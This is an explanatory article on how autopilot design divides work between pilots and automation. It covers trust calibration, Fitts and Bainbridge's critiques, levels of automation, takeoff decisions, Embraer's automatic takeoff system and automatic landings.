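# Human oversight in autopilot design, and whether leaving critical decisions to pilots makes automation more trustworthy

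## What autopilots do, what pilots do, and what trust means

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to hold or follow a path the pilots have set. International rules generally require one in aircraft with more than twenty seats, and on a typical airline flight it does most of the steering. The pilots choose the path, watch that the aircraft follows it, and usually fly the takeoff and landing by hand. Many people think this division makes autopilots trustworthy, because the machine does the routine work and humans handle the critical moments.

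Autopilots are older than airliners. The American firm Sperry developed the first gyroscopic autopilot in 1912. It connected instruments that sense the aircraft's heading and tilt to the elevators and rudder on the tail to keep the aircraft straight and level on a compass course. Lawrence Sperry, son of the inventor Elmer Sperry, demonstrated it in Paris in 1914 by flying with his hands off the controls in front of a crowd. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic on autopilot, including takeoff and landing.

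Automation also reduced the size of cockpit crews. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), written for NASA, traces the change. Automatic navigation systems replaced the navigator, and better radios replaced the radio operator. Devices that help manage the flight path and the aircraft's systems then made it feasible to fly large jets with a crew of two instead of three.

### One ordinary flight

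Before a two-hour flight in a twin-engined jet, the pilots enter the route into the flight management computer at the gate. The computer stores the route as a series of waypoints and calculates a course and a climb and descent profile. On the runway, one pilot advances the thrust levers. On Boeing types, the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, then holds takeoff thrust. Later in the flight, it can adjust power continuously to keep a speed the pilots have chosen. The pilot steers down the runway and lifts the nose by hand.

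During the climb, the flight director computes how far the nose should pitch and the wings should bank to follow the chosen path. It shows this as bars on the attitude display, and the pilot keeps the aircraft symbol on the bars. A little later the pilot engages the autopilot, which acts on the same kind of command directly. In Bombardier's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2003), the crew manual for a regional jet, flight control computers supply the guidance, the autopilot converts it into movements of the control surfaces, and the flight director displays steering commands for a pilot to follow manually. The bars can look much the same in both cases, and pilots sometimes lose track of whether they or the autopilot are following them. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), written mainly for pilots of smaller aircraft,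 lists that confusion as a common error.

When a controller tells the crew to leave the programmed route and fly due west, the pilot turns a knob to a heading of 270 degrees and presses the heading button. This selects heading mode. A mode is the task an automatic flight system is doing at a given moment. The system compares the present heading with the target, picks a direction of turn and a bank angle, usually no steeper than 30 degrees, and rolls the aircraft into the turn. The pilot then has to check the annunciator, a strip of the display that lists the modes, to confirm that heading mode has engaged. On the business jets covered by Bombardier's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2004), active modes appear in green and armed modes in white. An armed mode takes effect when a condition is met. For example, a crew climbing to 16,000 feet can arm altitude capture, and the autopilot levels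 off when the aircraft gets there.

An autopilot does only the task its mode defines. Heading mode does not follow the route in the flight management computer and, in the FAA's words, will fly the selected heading "until fuel starvation". In a light aircraft, an autopilot set to climb faster than the engine's power allows will fly the aircraft into a stall. The FAA also tells pilots never to push on the controls to "help" an engaged autopilot. The autopilot may trim against the pressure, sometimes to the limit, and in more than a few cases this has caused a total loss of control and a crash.

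Near the destination, the crew set up the approach. On most flights, one of the pilots then disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In thick fog, they may use an automatic landing system instead.

One pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path and energy, meaning its combined speed and height. The other, the pilot monitoring, cross-checks and handles anything that would distract the first, such as calls to the company. The captain and first officer can fill either role, though the captain ordinarily remains pilot in command and is legally responsible for the flight. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of recommendations to airlines, both pilots are responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and where it should be going, and both must be able to fly it there by hand. The FAA adds that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether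 autoflight systems are on or off". It reasons that airline policies that cover only the use of automation can shift responsibility for the path onto the equipment. But the FAA also says that airline pilots on average fly manually for only a small part of the time, usually just takeoff and landing.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers picture flying as a loop of sensing where the aircraft is, deciding what it should do, and moving the controls. A person is in the loop when the next step can't happen until they act, as when a pilot flies by hand or a system asks for approval before acting. A person is on the loop when the machine runs by itself while they supervise and can step in. On the flight above, the pilot was in the loop at takeoff and on it for most of the cruise. The turn to the west combined the two, since a human chose the heading and the autopilot flew it.

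Aviation researchers describe a pilot as "out of the loop" when the pilot has lost track of what the aircraft is doing because a machine has been controlling it. Unlike being "on the loop", which means supervising the automation, this is not a role that designers assign. A pilot whose job is to supervise can still be out of the loop, even if nothing on the instrument panel looks wrong.

One common problem is that pilots lose track of the autopilot's mode. Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS (2018), credits automation with a substantial share of the long improvement in airline safety, but warns that crews can lose awareness of the active mode or misunderstand how it interacts with the phase of flight. Billings pointed to an Aeromexico DC-10 climbing out of Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore. In both accidents the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was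 unsafe in the circumstances. Billings did not conclude that automated airliners were more dangerous than older ones. The accident record up to 1991 gave no sign that they were, and some sign that they were safer. But these accidents were of a new kind, and Billings thought most accidents of that kind were preventable.

### One in a billion

Regulators judge the equipment by how badly it could fail and how often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers seeking certification of transport aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one. The well-known one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each condition separately, not to the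 aircraft as a whole.

The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated roughly that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check this proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

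(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Suppose an airliner type has a thousand aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would occur about once in 330 years across the fleet. A hundred such conditions would together cause a catastrophe about every three years. The FAA does not regard these limits as accident-rate goals or expectations, and it will not accept even a good calculation where experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the limits because the service record has been acceptable when they are used together with fail-safe design.

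This calculation also includes the pilots. A manufacturer may take credit for crew action, which means assuming that the pilots will contain a given failure, provided they can do it without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The analysis has to consider what information the crew get, how complicated the response is and how quickly pilots react. The machine's certified safety therefore depends partly on a prediction of what pilots will do. The target also concerns failures, so it largely leaves out accidents like the one at Bangalore, where the automation worked as designed.

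### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines it more exactly as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or leaving it engaged.

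Usage figures alone are a poor measure of how much pilots trust an autopilot. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because setting it up would take too long. Self-confidence also affects use. Lee and See cite earlier experiments by Lee and Neville Moray in which operators who doubted their own skill were more inclined to use the automatic controller, while those who were confident in themselves and distrusted the system tended to stay with manual control.

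A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves reliance, whatever anyone feels about it. Lee and See compare people's trust in a system with its capability, and call trust calibrated when the two match. People can also trust a system more or less than it merits. Lee and See add that good calibration has to be specific. A pilot's trust should depend on the mode and the situation, because an autopilot that holds altitude faultlessly in cruise may perform poorly in another mode or in worse conditions.

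In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and a researcher at the avionics maker Honeywell, had already named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or let it bias their judgement. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and finally ran aground. Airliners have a warning that sounds if the crew try to take off with the aircraft wrongly configured, which its designers meant as a backup to the pilots' own checks. Billings described two accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, in which the crews apparently missed the check and the warning also failed. He suspected that after years of dependable service, pilots had come to rely on the warning as their main safeguard.

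Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, but Parasuraman and Riley put most of the blame on false alarms, and a simple calculation supports them. If a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds falsely on one flight in 100, crews will hear about 100 false alarms for each real one. A pilot who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

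Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard to human performance, leaving the operator's job as a by-product of the automation. A task "reserved" for pilots may therefore be theirs because they do it better, or only because nobody has yet found a way to automate it.

### The claim in two parts

The common account mixes a claim about design with a claim about its effect. The first is that autopilots reserve takeoff, landing and anomalies for the pilots, and the second is that this makes autopilots more trustworthy.

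It is only partly true that autopilots leave takeoffs, landings and anomalies to pilots. Airline pilots normally fly the takeoff, though the autothrottle often controls the thrust. They land by hand on most flights, but in the worst visibility the automatic system lands the aircraft while the crew supervise. Pilots and automation also share the handling of anomalies. Pilots must stand ready to take over when automation fails, but in 1991 Billings described an airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, that rearranged its own systems after certain hardware failures and left the crew less to do.

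The second claim is harder to assess because people say "trustworthy" when they mean "trusted". Keeping pilots in charge of critical moments might reassure passengers without making any flight safer, which would raise trust but not trustworthiness. It might also make the aircraft and crew safer together, if pilots handle those moments better than the equipment would. That depends on pilots staying in practice, and the FAA reports that analyses of accidents, incidents and routine operations have identified fading manual skill as a weakness. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and they recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. If they are right, reserving every critical decision for pilots would make an aircraft less trustworthy, at least when decisions must be made within seconds.

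## How designers decide which tasks to leave to people

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to the machine and which to the human. Designers leave some tasks to pilots on purpose and others by default. In a NASA report, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, Johnson examines the arrival and approach of a large jet. Whenever controllers clear the aircraft to a new altitude, a pilot has to dial that altitude into the autopilot's control panel. Designers deliberately left this step to pilots for safety, because the setting reminds the crew of the clearance and stops the automation from descending below it. The pilots also have to extend the flaps and landing gear, but only because nobody has automated those jobs.

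### The Fitts list

The best-known rule for dividing tasks between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. Its eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day are known as the Fitts list. They wrote that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, at repetitive work, at storing information briefly and then erasing it, at calculation and other deductive reasoning, and at doing many things at once. A designer following the list literally would give each task to whichever does it better.

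On an airliner, holding a heading for three hours is repetitive work that suits automation, while a failure that nobody foresaw calls for improvisation, which suits a pilot. Landing is harder to assign because it needs quick, precise control and also a judgement about whether to continue.

Fitts and his colleagues did not treat their list as a finished method, and they wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) identified several warnings in the original report that later writers had overlooked. Fitts's group urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They thought people could not decide well in an emergency unless they had already understood the situation for some time. They also suggested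 that a pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand.

The list also has a logical problem. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that once engineers describe a human task in the same terms as a machine's, they can in principle build a machine to do it, making the human unnecessary. Fitts had made much the same point in 1962, writing that if a machine couldn't match a person at some task, this only showed how little psychologists understood about how people did it. On that view, the human column contains only tasks that engineers can't yet automate. Fitts also called making such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

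### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential criticism came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was mainly about continuous-process industrial plants, but took some examples from flight decks. She defined an irony as a result directly opposite to the one expected. In one such irony, designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but still leave a person to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. That person has an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them.

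The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over if it fails, and both are harder than they look. Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas novices overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, as US regulators have since reported among airline pilots, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The machine also tends to hand over control when something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is unlikely to have either.

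Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the process is doing now. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare that way. Bainbridge added that early automated plants might be relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

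Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, as the takeoff warnings did when they did not sound at Detroit and Dallas. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

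An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Billings listed a China Airlines 747 accident off San Francisco among cases in which automation reached its limits with no warning and without the crew noticing. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail in an obvious way.

Bainbridge's most basic objection is that engineers install a machine because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then give a person the "impossible task" of checking those decisions. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is not clear why it should be good enough to assess them.

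Designers may leave a critical decision to pilots because of cost, custom or public opinion, and not because pilots handle it most safely. Bainbridge argued that people would always remain in automated systems because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Neither reason implies that a person does the task better. The automation around the decision may also take away the practice pilots need to make it well.

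Bainbridge's argument suggests that whether a machine or a person should respond to a failure depends on how much time there is. A system that is cheap and simple to shut down should shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. If there are several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For failures that fall between these, well-rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time, provided they practise often on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get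 the least practice.

Two studies that Bainbridge cited also raise doubts about flying by hand in an emergency. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single task better manually, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed them to think. Leaving emergency decisions to the pilot may work best if the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft.

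### Human-centred automation

The Air Transport Association, the trade body for US airlines, also complained that there was no scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks to automate and which to leave to pilots. It said the industry had once considered it appropriate to automate as much as possible, expecting this to reduce pilots' workload and improve safety, but accidents and incidents had since raised doubts.

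In his 1991 NASA report, Billings proposed human-centred automation, which treats automatic systems as tools for the pilot. He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, so they must be in command of it. To command, they have to be involved, which requires knowing what the automation is doing and being able to predict what it will do next.

Billings proposed a set of attributes that aircraft automation should have. It should be accountable and subordinate to the pilot, predictable, adaptable, comprehensible, simple, flexible, dependable and informative. It should also be error resistant, making mistakes harder to commit, and error tolerant, limiting the harm from those that still happen. He considered protecting against error the most important purpose automation could serve, since human error was the dominant cause of accidents.

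Ground proximity warning systems, which US transport aircraft began to carry in 1975, alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain. Accidents of that kind then declined sharply. These systems reverse the arrangement that Bainbridge criticised, in which people monitor the machine. The machine does the watching, which people do badly over long periods, and the pilot does the manoeuvre. In 1991, Billings noted that this system and the new wind shear and collision warnings were all advisory, leaving the pilot to fly the escape manoeuvre.

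His attributes can also conflict. A system that blocks a pilot's mistake is error resistant, but at that moment it isn't subordinate. Johnson describes a related problem, in which pilots remain responsible for an outcome but lack the information or the means to change it. The cognitive engineer David Woods called this the "responsibility-authority double-bind". Pilots in that position must monitor more, only because the law holds them responsible for what the automation does.

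Some of these ideas also appear in official design guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a human factors design standard, says that a system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and report when it fails or degrades.

### Stages and levels

Automation is rarely all or nothing, so designers also need a way to describe how much of a task the machine does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this in 1978, which Johnson reproduces.

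| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer suggests one option, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
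| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell the human |

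A single number for the level of automation can be misleading, because a machine may do most of one part of a task and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides tasks into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Classifying cockpit systems this way takes some judgement.

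Altitude hold is the simplest case. The crew set an altitude, say 30,000 feet, and the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose while the autothrottle maintains speed. The decision stage is at level 1 because the crew choose the altitude. The other stages are at about level 7 because the automation does all the work and the displays show the mode, target and result.

A collision-avoidance system detects signals from nearby aircraft, calculates whether one will come too close and, if so, commands the crew to climb or descend. It acquires and analyses the information without human help. Its command is at level 4 of the scale in the decision stage, because the computer selects the action and a pilot normally has to fly it. Pilots have less freedom than this level suggests, because procedures, which the scale doesn't cover, require them to follow the command promptly.

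In an automatic landing, the crew choose to use the system and set it up. It then follows radio beams to the runway, slows the descent just before touchdown and often steers along the runway afterwards. Sensing, analysis and movement of the controls are again at about level 7. The decision to continue is closer to level 6, because the landing goes ahead unless the crew stop it. When the wheels are a few seconds from the ground, though, the crew have less than the "plenty of time" that level 6 describes. An automatic landing therefore leaves the crew a smaller part in the decision than altitude hold does in cruise.

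The scale describes a design but does not show whether it is a good one. To judge that, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed looking first at how a given stage and level of automation affects the people who use it, and then at factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Under this test, unlike the Fitts list, a machine that does a task better than a pilot may still be the wrong choice if it leaves the pilot unable to do the rest of the job.

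Researchers have run many experiments on levels of automation, but the results are difficult to apply to working cockpits or control rooms. Replying to David Kaber, another researcher in the field, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and complained of a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life.

### Does a machine simply replace part of the pilot's work?

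Some researchers reject the question of which tasks to give to people and which to machines altogether. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized "MABA-MABA" lists, which set out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that such lists wrongly assume a machine can take over a piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They argued that designers should instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

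When a flight management computer takes over the descent, pilots no longer have to calculate the path, but they have to program the computer and work out what it is doing. Johnson gives the example of a vertical navigation mode that crews engage with a single button. Depending on the aircraft's position and other conditions, the system may raise or lower the nose to hold a speed, a path or an altitude. Interpreting that behaviour is a task that automation created. In a survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload.

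Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restated the objection more generally. They argue that one part can be swapped for another only when the parts don't interact, and that people and machines do interact. They cite a study of operating theatres in which a new patient monitor led anaesthetic teams to invent an elaborate set-up routine before each operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, work the designers had not planned for. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems mostly function because people make up for such gaps, and that designers imagine a worker who obeys instructions but becomes creative when necessary.

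In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that people need to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily when they think they should step in.

De Winter and Dodou defended the Fitts list against these criticisms. They said that theories of teamwork between people and machines help designers see what to consider, but are hard to test and don't give an engineer a way to decide whether to automate a particular function. The list, by contrast, makes clear predictions, which they thought had held up well. Machines had generally taken the routine work, while people kept diagnosis, planning and improvisation. They also pointed out that Fitts's group had expected automation to change human work long before the list's critics made the point.

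De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains how people have already divided tasks, not as a guide for engineering decisions. Even if they are right, the list can explain why pilots ended up with judgement and emergencies without showing that this division is the safest. The two sides also disagree less than it may seem. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose scale describes who does what, also wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

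### Starting from why the pilot is there

At NASA, Paul Schutte proposed starting instead by asking why the aircraft needs a pilot at all. In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams answered that the pilot is there largely to handle emergencies and unforeseen complex situations. They argued that the rest of the cockpit should keep the pilot fit for that role, so they would give the pilot some tasks even when a machine could do parts of them better.

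In the SAFEdeck design, pilots control both the aircraft and its automation through the stick and throttle. To join an airway, the pilot steers onto it, selects it and pulls a trigger, and the automation then follows it. Before the next major turn or change of altitude, the system alerts the pilot, who disconnects the automation, makes the change by hand and engages it again. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft makes the planned turn itself and sounds a warning that takes effort to silence, so that pilots don't come to rely on the automation to make the turn. If the pilot misses the following turn as well, the system treats the pilot as incapacitated, alerts air traffic control and heads for a suitable airport to land.

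This design assigns remembering and watching to the machine and regular action to the pilot. Barring a failure, the automation doesn't disconnect until a pilot has taken control. The design reserves some tasks for pilots that the Fitts list would give to the machine, such as ordinary turns in good weather, to keep pilots practised and aware of where the aircraft is.

Schutte and colleagues tested a simplified version with 24 experienced pilots who did not hold instrument ratings. Each flew four flights of about an hour in a simulator, using manual control, full automation or SAFEdeck. When the automation failed, pilots noticed sooner with SAFEdeck than with full automation. They also reported less mental demand and effort than when flying manually, and preferred SAFEdeck to both alternatives. Many of the other comparisons were not statistically significant, though all favoured SAFEdeck.

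The faster detection fits Bainbridge's argument that people supervise a process better when they take part in it. But the pilots were not airline crews, the simulator reproduced only part of the job, and the designers were testing their own idea. Four hours of flying was too short to show whether the design would preserve manual skill over a career, or whether pilots would still respond to its reminders after hearing them thousands of times.

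## Takeoff and landing

Takeoff and landing leave pilots less time to think than the rest of a normal flight. According to Boeing figures cited in *Use of a Monocular and Binocular Head-Worn Display* (Newton, Greenlee and colleagues, 2026), 14 of the 30 fatal accidents to large commercial jets between 2014 and 2024 happened on final approach or landing, which take up about 4% of a ninety-minute flight.

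During takeoff, pilots decide whether to stop or continue by comparing the plane's speed with a decision speed calculated at the gate. In an automatic landing, their main job is to decide whether to let the autopilot finish.

### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

Before departure, the crew enter the aircraft's weight, the runway's length and condition, the wind and the temperature into a computer, which calculates the decision speed, V1. This is the highest speed at which the pilots can begin to stop and still halt within the distance available, and the lowest at which they can continue after an engine failure and reach a height of 35 feet within the takeoff distance. The crew stop if an engine fails below V1, but if it fails above V1, they take off on the remaining power and come back to land.

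At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 metres of runway per second. Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the pilot begins to stop two seconds late, while the aircraft is still gaining 2 metres per second every second. It covers another 148 metres before the brakes come on, and by then it is moving at 76 metres per second. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 963 metres to stop instead of 864. In total, the delay adds nearly 250 metres. US certification rules add a margin to the stopping distance equal to the ground covered in two seconds at V1, but here that is only 144 metres, which would not be enough.

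Airlines therefore settle as much of the decision as they can before the aircraft moves. Many allow only the captain to order a stop. The captain keeps a hand on the thrust levers until V1 and then removes it, which makes a late change of mind less likely. Above roughly 80 to 100 knots, crews stop only for a short list of reasons, such as an engine failure, a fire or a belief that the aircraft can't fly. Some airliners, including the Airbus A320, also hold back minor warnings from 80 knots until the aircraft is well into its climb. The pilots still make the decision, but mostly by checking whether something on the list has happened.

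Pilots don't have to fly by hand for long after takeoff. US airline rules normally forbid crews to use the autopilot below 500 feet during this phase, or below twice the height the aircraft could lose in an autopilot malfunction, whichever is higher. Regulators have often approved lower limits for particular aircraft types. Crews may engage the autopilot at 400 feet on many Boeing 737s, and at 100 feet on the A320 if at least five seconds have passed since it left the ground. Many pilots choose to fly by hand for longer.

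### Automatic takeoff

The US Air Force transport that crossed the Atlantic in 1947 took off automatically, but airlines did not adopt the idea. Fog was a strong reason to automate landing but a weaker one to automate takeoff, because a pilot who can see a short stretch of centreline lights can usually keep an aircraft straight on the runway. The commercial case for automatic takeoff comes from short runways.

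On 30 November 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, had certified an automatic takeoff system for its E195-E2 jet. According to AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*, Embraer says it is the first such system certified for a commercial aircraft.

New Atlas' *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* describes how the crew use the system. They line up on the runway, arm it, engage the autothrottle and set takeoff thrust. The pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline, with some help from automatic rudder commands. At rotation speed, the software raises the nose, limiting the angle so that the tail doesn't hit the runway. Once the wheels leave the ground, it pitches up more steeply. *Automatic takeoffs are coming for passenger jets* (Prisco, 2024) reports that the ordinary autopilot and autothrottle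 take over at 200 feet.

The pilots keep their hands on the controls during the automatic takeoff but must not pull. According to FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, the system disengages if either pilot tries to raise the nose. It also disengages after a single failure, leaving the pilots to fly.

An Embraer engineer, Patrice London, told Prisco that "the system is better than the pilots" because it performs every takeoff the same way. This consistency lets airlines plan shorter takeoffs and carry more fuel or passengers. In 2024 Embraer estimated that the system could add up to 650 kilometres to the aircraft's range from London City Airport. The engineer's claim is about how precisely the system raises the nose, which is the sort of task the Fitts list assigns to machines. FlightGlobal quotes an Embraer executive as saying that the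 standard procedures remain the same, so the crew still makes the V1 decision on whether to stop.

Existing takeoff rules assume that a pilot raises the nose at a set speed, so regulators had to decide how much the software could deviate from it. According to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026), the FAA proposed in October that the largest expected error in rotation speed could lengthen the takeoff by no more than 1% over the flight manual figure with both engines running, and not at all with one engine failed. US and European approvals were still pending at the start of December, according to Up in the Sky's *Deze Embraer kan straks zelf opstijgen* (2026). Embraer gave no date for the system to enter service, according to The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026).

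Airbus automated more of the flight, but only in trials. AIN's *Keeping the Pilot in the Loop on Flight to Autonomy* reports that in June 2020 Airbus finished a two-year project on automatic taxiing, takeoff and landing with an A350-1000. The aircraft found the runway with cameras and image-recognition software, without the radio beams that ordinary automatic landings need. Airbus made more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video for developing the software. Six flights, with five takeoffs and landings each, tested the automatic system. Thirty landings can show that the idea works, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail. A system that failed once in every 20 landings would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 in a row.

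The Californian company Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, including taxiing, for the Cessna Caravan, a small single-engined aircraft often used for cargo. In 2023 the FAA accepted the company's certification plan, which sets out how it intends to prove that the system is safe, but this did not amount to approving the system itself. Later that year the company flew a Caravan with nobody aboard while a pilot supervised from the ground.

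### An automatic landing, step by step

Most automatic landings rely on the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio beams sent from the runway. An antenna beyond the far end transmits the localizer, which marks the centreline. Another beside the touchdown area transmits the glideslope, which marks a descent of about three degrees.

The crew tune the aircraft's receivers to the beams and arm approach mode. The autopilot turns onto the localizer, then descends along the glideslope. The pilots check each mode change on the annunciator, but that check can mislead them. In 2020 the FAA warned about a fault on the Boeing 787 that could appear when the aircraft met the localizer at an angle of more than 40 degrees. AIN reports that the annunciator showed the localizer mode the pilots expected while the aircraft flew through the beam and began descending on the glideslope. A crew could catch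 this only by also watching the aircraft's path.

For an automatic landing, the crew normally engage two or three autopilots. On several Boeing types, the display then shows "LAND 3" if enough equipment is working to complete the landing after a failure, and "LAND 2" if less backup equipment is available. The autothrottle holds the approach speed. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, becomes the main reference for the last part of the descent.

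Near the ground, the system lines the nose up with the runway if a crosswind has pushed it to one side. At about 50 feet it begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent, and the autothrottle reduces power to idle. After touchdown, many systems follow the localizer along the runway, using the rudder and sometimes the nosewheel, while the automatic brakes slow the aircraft. The pilots usually select reverse thrust themselves, and they disconnect the autopilot to taxi.

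At a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, the aircraft loses about 11.7 feet per second. It would reach the ground in about 17 seconds from 200 feet, 8.6 seconds from 100 feet and 4.3 seconds from 50 feet, although the flare adds a little time at the end. There is even less time to correct an error in position. If a small sideways correction takes ten seconds at 180 knots, the aircraft travels about 3,000 feet while making it. At a height of 300 feet, the touchdown point is still about 6,000 feet ahead, but at 100 feet it is only 2,000 feet ahead, so the aircraft must already be in the right place by then.

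Regulators sort low-visibility approaches into categories. Each has a decision height, at which the pilots must be able to see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. If they can't, they go around, which means climbing away to try again or fly elsewhere. Each category also has a minimum runway visual range, the distance a pilot on the centreline can see along the runway. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024), a history of automatic landing, gives the limits for each category, though regulators have since changed some of the details.

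| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | more than 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | more than 350 metres |
| IIIA | below 100 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIB | below 50 feet | 50 metres |
| IIIC | none | none |

In practice, the crew still need some visibility to find their way off the runway, even when the aircraft can land without it.

Pilots often estimate that about one in a hundred airline landings is automatic. This is a rule of thumb, and the share must vary with the weather and the airline. Crews make some automatic landings in clear weather to keep themselves and their equipment qualified.

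The share of automatic landings is low partly because they reduce an airport's capacity. An aircraft leaving the runway can reflect the localizer signal and disturb it for the next arrival, so controllers have to leave longer gaps. Wind also limits their use. Automatic landing systems hold a steady path better than they respond to gusts, and manufacturers restrict the conditions in which crews may use them. On the Boeing 747-400 the limit is a crosswind of 25 knots. Fog and strong wind seldom occur together, so crews can usually rely on the autopilot when they can't see and land by hand when the air is too rough for it.

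### Full automation in Britain, a pilot in the loop in America

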